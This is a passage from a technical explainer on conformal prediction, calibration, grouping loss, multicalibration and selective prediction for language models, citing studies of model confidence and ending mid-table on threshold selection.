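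Cost-weighting requires someone to decide how much worse one error is than another, and physicians can reasonably disagree about that. It also makes estimates less precise. A random sample of 900 outputs from the running example would contain four or five critical cases. One error among them would add about 1.1 to the estimated cost per output, nine times model B's true cost of 0.12. An evaluator can get a steadier estimate by measuring the error rates on critical and ordinary cases separately and combining them according to each group's share of all cases.

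### Prediction sets with a guaranteed average

Measuring accuracy more carefully still leaves a user with one answer that may be wrong. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, instead gives the user a set of possible answers large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability. This probability, called the target coverage, is 1 − α, where α is the miss rate the user will accept.

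Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who wants to tell a patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, works as follows with α at 5%:

1. Divide the records of past patients into two parts, and fit any prediction model to the first part.
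2. Use the model to predict the outcome of each patient in the second part, called the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. With n calibration patients, sort the errors and take the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 patients, this is the 95th smallest error. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus q.

If the model predicts a drop of 12 mmHg and q is 3, the doctor tells the patient to expect a drop of 9 to 15 mmHg. The method works because the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients. If all 100 errors, including the new patient's unknown one, are ranked by size, the new one is equally likely to be in any position. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than q. This guarantee is called distribution-free because it holds for any distribution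 of the data. It also holds for any prediction model, but a poor model produces wider intervals. For questions with a fixed list of answers, the method scores how implausible each answer is and keeps those that score below a threshold set in the same way.

However, the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average across all patients but not necessarily within each group. Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor's intervals could be right for 95% of all patients and for none of those under 25. If 4% of patients are under 25, the intervals would only need to contain the true outcome for about 99% of the others. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) gives a less extreme example, with 99% coverage on easy inputs and 50% on hard ones. This meets a 95% target if no more than about 8% of inputs are hard. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates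 via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where coverage can be above the target on easy prompts and below it on hard ones.

Lee and Ren (2025) simulated this failure in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*. They drew inputs evenly between 0 and 10 and made the outcomes five times as variable above 8 as below. Split conformal prediction with an 80% coverage target used one interval width everywhere, which was too narrow for the variable region. Even if the model's central predictions were exactly right, such intervals would contain the true outcome about 93% of the time below 8 and only about 28% of the time above it. With a score that accounted for the changing variability, ordinary split conformal prediction did well in both regions. Good design can therefore make coverage more even in practice, but it doesn't change the guarantee.

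### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

The patient would prefer a conditional guarantee of at least 95% coverage for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can provide this without assumptions about the data. In Barber and colleagues' restatement, intervals with this property for every possible distribution must have infinite expected length at almost every input whose exact value has zero probability. That includes any input with a continuous measurement, such as an exact weight.

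Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give a short proof. In outline:

1. Pick an input x that has zero probability of appearing in the data.
2. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only at x, where every possible answer is equally likely.
3. The data almost surely contain no case at x, so they look the same in both worlds. The method therefore behaves the same way at x in both.
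4. The guarantee has to hold in the second world too. The set at x must therefore have a 95% chance of containing an answer picked at random from all the possible ones, so on average it must contain 95% of them.

On a question with four options, the average set would have to contain 3.8 options. A system could do equally well by listing all four options 95% of the time and none the rest of the time. If the answer is a number with no upper limit, the same argument applies to ever wider ranges, so the expected length of the range is infinite.

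A written prompt has a small but positive probability of appearing, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models, but its proof gives almost the same bound. If a prompt has probability p and there are n calibration examples, the chance that it appears among them is at most np, and the set must contain, on average, at least a fraction 0.95 − np of the possible answers. With 1,000 examples and a one-in-a-million prompt, that fraction is 94.9% instead of 95%.

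A model can still have good coverage at every input it receives. The theorem shows that no guarantee of this can hold for every distribution, because the data can never rule out a distribution where coverage is poor at some input.

### Why protecting every group costs so much

Barber and colleagues next weakened the requirement to 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, including groups nobody has thought of. The ε/δ bound gives a simple way to achieve this. If the overall miss rate is at most αδ, the miss rate in any group of share δ or more is at most αδ/δ, which is α. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, this method means using 99.5% intervals for everyone.

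In the running example, where δ is 0.5%, the overall miss rate would have to be 0.025%, the same figure derived earlier from the average alone. If the model's errors are normally distributed, an interval with 95% coverage extends about 2 standard deviations on each side of the prediction, and one with 99.975% coverage about 3.7. If extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the interval must be far wider. Split conformal prediction also needs at least 3,999 calibration cases for 99.975% coverage, because with fewer its interval is infinite.

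Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do much better than this simple one. Their lower bound implies that such a method's intervals can be, on average, at most a fraction α shorter than the shortest intervals with an overall miss rate of αδ. If α is 5%, they can be at most 5% shorter.

The proof relies on the number of groups. Imagine a very large register of patients in which no two have exactly the same features. Take the 10% whose blood pressure responded most unusually for people with their characteristics. A list of each member's exact features defines this group without mentioning blood pressure, so the method has to protect it. The method cannot identify the patients on the list, because its data are a small sample from the register and will almost never include the same patient twice. To cover 95% of this group, it must give everyone intervals wide enough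 to include the most unusual outcomes.

### Naming the groups in advance

No doctor would care about a group defined by such a list. The problem is much easier if the developer names the groups before calibration, such as patients under 25 and patients aged 25 to 35. The developer then runs split conformal prediction separately in each group, so each group gets its own q and its own 95% guarantee.

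The drawback is that every group needs enough calibration cases. With an α of 5%, the minimum for a finite interval is 19. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) shows why no fixed rule that uses only the group's own data can work with fewer. Suppose there are nine calibration cases and one new case, and exactly one of the ten would be a miss unless the set included every possible answer. That case has a one-in-ten chance of being the new one, and when it is, none of the nine calibration cases shows a problem. One in ten is more than 5%, so the rule has to include every possible answer whenever all nine calibration cases are free of problems.

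This minimum is lower than the 60 checks needed earlier because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so a particular set of 19 may give a miss rate well above 5%. Sixty checks without an error give 95% confidence about the particular model checked.

Aldirawi and Guo also cover losses other than a plain miss, as long as the loss has a known maximum B and never grows when the prediction set gets larger. Their rule adds an imaginary case with loss B to the calibration cases and requires that the average loss not exceed the target α, so each group needs at least B/α − 1 calibration cases. If the maximum loss is 10 and the target is 0.05, the minimum is 199 cases per group. The guarantee for each group can therefore account for how serious different mistakes are, but a higher maximum loss requires more data.

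The groups can depend on the true answer as well as the input, which helps when critical cases are hard to recognise beforehand. A developer could set the threshold for the answer "emergency" using only past patients who had emergencies. The system would then keep "emergency" on its list of possible answers for at least 95% of future patients with emergencies. If the model is bad at distinguishing emergencies from other cases, "emergency" will also appear on the lists of many people with minor complaints.

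Groups often overlap, since a patient can be both under 25 and diabetic. Calibrating every combination separately quickly runs out of data, because ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. Aldirawi and Guo study two alternatives. The first calibrates each group separately and gives a person in several groups every answer that appears in any of those groups' sets. The second calibrates the final sets directly. Both keep the guarantee for every named group, and neither always gives smaller sets than the other. Either would help with the reference-class problem in the example of Alfred at the rodeo. No one has to decide whether he counts as a Canadian or as a former scout, because the guarantee holds within both groups, although it still does not hold for Alfred alone.

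### Simple families of groups and smooth data

Some families of groups are broader than a few named groups but don't include every possible group. One example is the family of groups of the form "all patients within some distance of a given patient". Barber and colleagues measure the size of a family by its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset. For groups defined by distance, the VC dimension is one more than the number of features. Their method gives each person the widest interval required by any sufficiently large group in the family that includes that person.

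With n calibration cases, the method gives nearly the narrowest possible intervals of its kind if the VC dimension is well below δn/(log n)². If the dimension is more than about twice the number of data points, protecting the family requires intervals as wide as protecting every group would. In the running example, δn/(log n)² is only about 4 even with 100,000 calibration cases. Setting aside a constant that the theory does not specify, that limit allows only groups based on very few features, while a language model represents each prompt with thousands of numbers.

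Another approach lets the threshold vary with a chosen list of d features and guarantees coverage for weighted averages built from those features. This is closely related to multicalibration, which the next section explains. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) cites an earlier bound of Kd/(n + 1) on how far coverage can be from its target, where K limits how much weight the average can put on any one input. If the weights average one, a group that makes up a share δ of cases requires K = 1/δ. With ten features, 100,000 calibration cases and a critical set that makes up 0.5% of cases, the bound is about 2 percentage points. That is accurate enough to be useful if the ten features can describe the critical set.

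The impossibility proofs also fail if nearby inputs are known to have similar outcomes, because the second world can then no longer differ from the real one at just one point. Localised methods use this assumption by giving more weight to calibration cases near the new input. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) gives a coverage bound at a chosen input under conditions of this kind. But in many dimensions, there are few nearby cases. In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026), the error in coverage shrinks like (log n/n)^(s/(2s + d)), where d is the number of dimensions and s measures smoothness. With s = 1 and 100,000 cases, this is about 0.05 in one dimension and 0.47 in ten, again ignoring a constant.

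Stronger assumptions give stronger guarantees. Tibshirani and colleagues note that the textbook prediction interval for linear regression has exactly 95% coverage at every input. This requires the outcome to be a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise with the same spread everywhere. Someone who relies on the guarantee for a single patient is relying on these assumptions, and Lee and Ren's simulation shows how badly intervals of one width can perform when the spread varies.

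### Limiting how uneven the misses can be

Lee and Ren limit how unevenly misses can be spread without fixing a list of groups in advance. They consider the miss rate in a neighbourhood around each possible input. An ordinary conformal guarantee limits the average of these miss rates to α. Lee and Ren instead limit the average of their k-th powers to α^k, which penalises high miss rates more heavily as k increases. The share of neighbourhoods with a miss rate of t or more is then at most (α/t)^k. With α at 10%, the share with a miss rate of 20% or more is at most 50% when k is 1, 25% when k is 2 and 12.5% when k is 3.

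The case of k = 2 requires estimating squared miss rates, which is awkward because the data usually contain only one outcome for each input. Lee and Ren draw neighbourhoods at random and assign two calibration cases to each, giving more weight to cases near the centre. The probability that two independent cases from the same neighbourhood both miss is the square of that neighbourhood's miss rate, so the method widens the prediction sets until double misses are rare enough. In the simulation, it reduced the miss rate across most inputs by using wider intervals than split conformal prediction. With the better score, the two methods gave similar results.

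In the running example, suppose the critical cases fill whole neighbourhoods that together make up 0.5% of the total. Keeping their miss rate to 5% through the average alone requires an α of 0.025%. With k = 2, the bound on their miss rate improves from α/δ to α/√δ, so an α of about 0.35% is enough. Higher values of k would help more, but they need so much data that Lee and Ren recommend k = 2 for most purposes.

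Colombo similarly shows that knowing how much coverage varies between inputs can improve on the simple ε/δ argument. With a 95% target, that argument guarantees at least 50% coverage on nine-tenths of inputs. Colombo estimated the variance of coverage on a standard image-classification dataset at about 0.007. If that estimate is accurate, the guarantee rises from 50% to about 70%. The bound still sets no minimum coverage for the remaining tenth of inputs.

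Lee and Ren's guarantee has a different gap, because it applies to neighbourhoods rather than individual inputs. If the description of an asthma attack closely resembles those of many milder cases, its neighbourhood can have a low miss rate even though the method misses the attack every time.

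## What a calibrated confidence says about one answer

A prediction set deals with uncertainty by giving several possible answers. A model can instead give one answer and a probability that it is correct, such as 80%. If Bob's model did this, he could trust some answers more than others instead of applying the 90% benchmark average to all of them. Researchers usually require such probabilities to be calibrated, which means that a share p of the answers given confidence p are correct.

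### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, for every value s, the answers it gives with stated confidence s are correct with probability s. Like accuracy, calibration depends on the distribution of questions, so a model can be calibrated on trivia and badly calibrated on law.

Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 answers from a model that uses only three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
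|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 80% | 0 points |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 10, or 7 points. The model's average confidence is 83.5% and its accuracy is 80.5%, so overall it is overconfident by 3 points. This is less than the ECE because underconfidence in the first row offsets some of the overconfidence in the last.

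Models can state many levels of confidence, so evaluators sort the answers into bins, often ten. The choice of bins affects the ECE. With a single bin for all 1,000 answers, it would be 3 points instead of 7.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so an answer given with 80% confidence has a squared difference of 0.04 if correct and 0.64 if wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true confidence. But the score doesn't measure calibration alone, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right or when its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

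### Always stating the base rate

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a city and a forecaster says "30%" every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help someone decide whether to take an umbrella on Tuesday. Similarly, a model with 90% accuracy would be calibrated if it attached 90% confidence to every answer, but Bob would learn only the model's overall accuracy, which he already knew.

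The Brier score does reflect the difference. The constant forecast scores 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. A forecaster who correctly divides the days into half with a 50% chance of rain and half with a 10% chance is also calibrated, but scores 0.17.

Forecasts of this kind can do harm. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that makes little effort to learn about a disadvantaged group and gives every member the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the group's average repayment rate, the prediction is calibrated within the group, yet the lender will turn away members who would have repaid. A forecaster can also deliberately produce numbers that look calibrated, which a later section covers.

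### Grouping loss

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer, but is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 65% of the time on the other half. It is calibrated because its overall accuracy is also 80%. But the chance of a correct answer is not 80% in either half. Someone who gets an answer from the weaker half faces a 35% risk of error, rather than the 20% implied by the stated confidence.

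Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, separate three quantities that are easy to confuse. S is the stated confidence, C is the share of correct answers among all those with that confidence, and Q is the true chance of being right on the case at hand. Calibration compares S with C. The grouping loss measures how much Q varies around C, and under the Brier score the three fit together as follows:

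expected Brier score = average of (S − C)² + average of (C − Q)² + average of Q(1 − Q)

In the example, the first term, the calibration loss, is zero. The second, the grouping loss, is 0.0225 because Q always differs from C by 0.15. The third is 0.1375, the score the model would get if it stated 95% on one half and 65% on the other. The three terms add up to 0.16.

The grouping loss can be much larger than this. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of people, when everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another do. High accuracy doesn't rule this out either, because accuracy depends only on which side of the decision threshold each score falls on. A classifier can therefore have the best possible accuracy and still give scores far from Q.

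No one can observe Q directly, but an evaluator can take answers with the same confidence, divide them by some feature and compare the accuracy of the parts. If the feature separates the two halves in the example, the evaluator finds the whole loss of 0.0225. If both parts contain the same mix of the two halves, each will be about 80% correct and the loss will appear to be zero. The method therefore gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used it to find grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, especially on data unlike the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) later applied the same estimate to the confidence scores of language models.

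In a more recent case, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scored answers by semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times. For one small model, many trivia questions scored near zero because the repeated answers agreed, but some of those answers were wrong. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of each question. Within this near-zero group, it often gave higher risk scores to the questions the model got wrong. So the model's internal state held information about which answers were wrong that semantic entropy did not capture.

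### Calibration within many groups

Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate the grouping loss, while Hébert-Johnson and colleagues try to reduce it through multicalibration. This requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) explains why this matters for language models, using questions about US state capitals and about citations for theorems in functional analysis. A model can be calibrated overall while it is underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations. In practice, calibration also differs by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested eight model families in over 100 languages and found systematic differences between English and other languages.

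In outline, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any predictor and a list of groups.
2. For each group and each level of confidence, compare the stated confidence with the share of answers that are correct.
3. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, move the confidence of those answers to the measured share.
4. Repeat until no such difference remains.

If citations were the less accurate half of the 80% model's questions, the algorithm would lower the confidence on them to 65% and raise it to 95% on the rest. Correcting one group can make another overlapping group miscalibrated, but the process has to stop eventually, for the same reason that Roth and Tolbert's method for reconciling two models does. Later checks depend on earlier corrections, which creates the same risk as reusing one test set. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues control this risk with methods from differential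 privacy, which limit how much any single record can affect the result.

The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million doubles it. But in the paper's bound, halving the tolerance multiplies the data needed by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because it grows in proportion to the number of groups. If each group is defined by four out of 1,000 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 41 billion groups. A faster search has to exploit some structure in them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the task is in general as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, an algorithm must find a rule that predicts noisy labels better than chance whenever some rule in a given class does, and computer scientists believe no fast general method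 exists.

However, correcting a predictor to make it multicalibrated raises its squared error slightly at most, and any large correction lowers that error.

The guarantee still holds only on average within each group. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), which defines groups by the prompt and the response, notes that if medicine is one of the groups, users can trust the scores on average across medical questions. The table below shows how little such an average may tell users about one question. It gives a model's accuracy on four equally large sets of questions, all of which the model answers with a stated confidence of 80%.

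| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 95% | 65% |
| Legal | 65% | 95% |

The model is calibrated on medical questions, on legal questions, in English and in Swahili, yet its confidence is off by 15 points in every combination of subject and language. Requiring calibration on those four combinations too would fix this, but the model could still be miscalibrated on smaller groups within them, such as particular kinds of medical questions in Swahili. Ensuring calibration on every possible group would require essentially perfect predictions, which no one can learn from a small sample.

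### Whether one answer has a true probability

The definition of grouping loss assumes a true chance Q of being right on each case. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that once a model has given its answer, the objective probability that the answer is correct is either 0 or 1. If Q is always 0 or 1 in the 80% example, Q(1 − Q) is always zero and the grouping loss becomes the whole 0.16. The size of the loss therefore depends on what information Q takes into account.

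Outcomes can't reveal the true probability of a single event. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) compares two worlds whose weather records would look the same. In one, the probability of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time, so the probability on any given day is 0 or 1.

Patients can be in the same position as Alfred at the rodeo. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reviews cases in which valid medical models using different risk factors gave the same person very different risk estimates.

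*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) surveys how statisticians and philosophers have tried to make sense of such figures. Some start from group frequencies and try to derive a risk for each member, which Dawid concludes can't be done entirely satisfactorily. Others take individual risks as basic and ask what they imply about group frequencies. This approach leads to essentially unique values, but only relative to a specified body of information, and usually no one can compute them. Dawid still considers individual risk a deeply problematic concept, though useful in practice.

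Switching to another theory of probability may not solve the reference-class problem. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports Alan Hájek's argument that basically every interpretation of probability has its own version of it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities when they build models, and two reference classes that give different probabilities are therefore not conflicting estimates of a single true value.

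Another response is to judge predictors without referring to true probabilities. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) proposes simulating outcomes from the predictor's probabilities and checking whether any test in a chosen collection can distinguish them from real outcomes. In the rain example, a predictor that always gives a 50% chance would pass unless one of the tests used God's list.

Dawid's relative reading seems the most useful for Bob. Suppose his question is of a kind the 80% model gets right 65% of the time. Then 80% is correct relative to the model's stated confidence alone, and 65% is correct relative to both the confidence and the kind of question. He has no reason to ignore the extra information, so he should use 65%.

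Institutions that make many decisions can also handle disputed cases separately. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two models still disagree after the best efforts to reconcile their predictions. They concede that they can say nothing about his true probability. But because there are few people like him, an institution can send each case to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours the person.

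### How well language models state their confidence

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones. Bob only asks the questions he finds hard, so the answers he gets are likely to overstate their confidence.

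The LifeEval test uses questions for which the actual probability that an answer is correct, which is usually unknown, can be calculated. The model receives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the actual probability, given the person's age and sex. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

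Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, did better on LifeEval than other models. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest, so the best reasoning models adjusted their confidence to each question rather than just stating a suitable average. However, LifeEval questions all have the same form, and a model can easily identify what makes one harder than another.

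ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were puzzles or calculations, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that.

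The researchers conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Their evidence is weak at the top of the ranking, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, has the same rounded Brier score as Claude Opus 4.6. Claude was also underconfident on all four kinds of question, so its good score must come partly from how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was right on only 41% of its proof tasks but had a calibration error of 0.13, close to the 0.12 of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1. Other models had much larger calibration errors. At the highest level of confidence, the error was under 1 point for GPT-5.2, 5 points for Claude and 12 for Gemini. For someone who plans to act only on a model's most confident answers, the error at that level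 is more useful than the average.

Small models often state confidences that carry almost no information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence on more than 90% of answers, whether right or wrong. Their internal activity may still contain better information about accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads an estimate of accuracy from a model's internal activity and steers the stated confidence to match it. This substantially reduced calibration error.

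### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token, or small unit of text, that it generates, so researchers can compute a confidence from these probabilities without asking the model for one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that this number is not interchangeable with the confidence the model states, since a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly on the other. Users mostly see the stated confidence, along with signals such as hedging.

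Comparisons of stated confidence and token probability have reached different conclusions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that one reason is that the probability of an answer's tokens depends on the text before them. The study took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and computed the token probability in different contexts. The average token score was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the original prompt, which asked for both an answer and a confidence.

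The average ECE of the token scores hardly changed, at 0.309 in the first context and 0.308 in the second, because underconfidence had turned into overconfidence, but the scores ranked answers much better in the second context. Kim and Kang measured ranking by the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless score. This probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757 for the token scores and stayed at 0.702 for the stated confidence, so the context determined which kind of confidence looked better at ranking answers. The stated confidence had the higher average ECE, 0.433, in both contexts, although the order was reversed for some models and question sets.

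### What post-training does

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions, reason well or give answers people prefer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied how these stages affect calibration in over 650 experiments. They asked each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and treated the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. When base models answered directly, this confidence was well calibrated in nearly all cases, even for models with under a billion parameters.

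Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation with a model that gives the same answer 70% of the time on certain questions but is right on only 60% of them. The model could predict its training text better by making that answer slightly less likely whenever its share is 70%. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would help. They then assume that pretraining makes these adjustments if they are easy to learn. For an adjustment to be easy to learn, the model must be able to predict its own spread of answers before it writes the first word.

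This theory gives no reason to expect calibration in two common situations. The first is post-training that maximises a reward, since the reward doesn't penalise wrong probabilities the way text prediction does. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. In one family of models, the base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version trained further on human preferences.

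The second is step-by-step reasoning, where the model can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. For grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 attempts was well below 100%. So someone who repeats a question and counts the answers can't treat the level of agreement as a probability without knowing how the model was trained and prompted.

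### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't penalize wrong guesses or depend on the model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from it, so an answer with stated confidence q receives 1 − (1 − q)² if it is correct and −q² if it is wrong.

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². For example, an answer with an 80% chance of being correct earns 0.64 on average if the model states 80%, and 0.60 if it states 100%. Since p² rises with p, the model also earns the most on average by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

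Some proper scoring rules lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct would score −0.31 on average even if the model stated its confidence honestly, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would score 0. The model would therefore learn to give wrong answers deliberately.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. With the ordinary reward, it reached 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, the same ECE it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the ECE fell to 0.03. On mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The gains were smaller on six question sets unlike the training data, where the average ECE was 0.21 with the new reward, 0.46 with the ordinary one and 0.40 before training.

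A base-rate forecaster that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.235. The trained model had an ECE of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.21. Its confidence therefore carried some information about individual answers, but not much more than its average accuracy did. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

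### Judging a question before answering it

A model can also estimate its chance of answering a question correctly before attempting it, so that it can pass hard questions to a stronger system. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to overestimate what they can solve, and tested ways to reduce this through training. In the mathematics tests, a question counted as solvable if the model answered it correctly at least once in five attempts.

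One model trained on explanations written by a stronger model chose to attempt 82.4% of the questions and could solve 81.8%, so its overall estimate of its ability was almost perfect. But it made the right choice about whether to attempt a question only 79.0% of the time. That is better than picking questions at random at the same rate, which would be right about 71% of the time, but worse than attempting every question, which would be right 81.8% of the time.

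Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for each correct choice, raised the figure to 87.8% and preserved their ability to solve problems. Training them to output only the choice, with no reasoning, cut their mathematics performance to about a third of its original level on average.

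## Selective prediction: answering only when confidence is high

Even if a model's confidence is well calibrated, Bob still has to decide whether 80% is enough to write down the answer. In selective prediction, the developer makes this decision in advance by setting a confidence threshold. The system answers only when its confidence passes the threshold and otherwise abstains, which may mean replying "I don't know" or passing the question to a person or a stronger model. The accepted answers are usually more accurate than the model's answers overall, and statistical methods can guarantee a limit on their error rate, though that limit is still an average over all the accepted answers.

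### When to abstain

A selective system consists of a predictor, a score for how likely each answer is to be correct, and a threshold. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes the system's performance by its answer rate, which is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers. A stricter threshold lowers the answer rate and usually the selective risk too.

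C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 where the threshold should be if the costs are known. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) restates the rule, the system should abstain when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. Suppose a wrong answer costs L, abstaining costs c, and a correct answer costs nothing. If the answer has probability p of being correct, answering costs (1 − p)L on average, so the system should answer when

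p ≥ 1 − c/L

The confidence threshold for answering is 90% if an error is 10 times as bad as abstaining, and 99.9% if it is 1,000 times as bad. A single threshold for all questions is therefore right only if errors on all of them are about equally bad.

Chow's rule also needs the correct p for each input. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, note that a classifier's highest class probability is the best possible score if its probabilities are calibrated, but that calibrated probabilities are often unavailable for open-ended outputs such as image captions. Calibration alone is not quite enough, since a model that always states its base rate is calibrated but gives every input the same confidence, so a threshold can't separate likely errors from the rest. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities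 contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

The rule can also apply partway through an answer. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small network to estimate, from a language model's internal activity as it reasons, the chance that its final answer will be correct. The system stops when this estimate falls below the value of abstaining. On olympiad mathematics, Phi-3 answered 16% of problems correctly when it never abstained. When it abstained on 90% of problems, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for other ways of choosing when to abstain. Per 1,000 problems, that means 64 correct answers and 36 wrong ones, instead of about 160 correct and 840 wrong.

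Developers often find it hard to assign a penalty to abstaining. In 2005, Tadeusz Pietraszek proposed setting a maximum acceptable selective risk instead and answering as many questions as possible within that limit. Most recent work on language models takes this approach.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) showed how to add a selection rule with a guaranteed risk to a trained classifier. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the same idea to language models. In outline:

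1. Collect a held-out set of questions from the same distribution as the users' questions. Record the model's score on each one and whether its answer is correct.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the answers that pass and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true selective risk at that threshold.
4. Choose the most permissive threshold whose bound does not exceed the target.

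For example, suppose the developer has 1,000 held-out questions, the model answers 900 correctly, and the target selective risk is at most 5%. The last column of the table uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the error rate at which the model would make as few errors as observed, or fewer, only 5% of the time.

| Confidence required | Answers accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
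|---|---|---|---|---|
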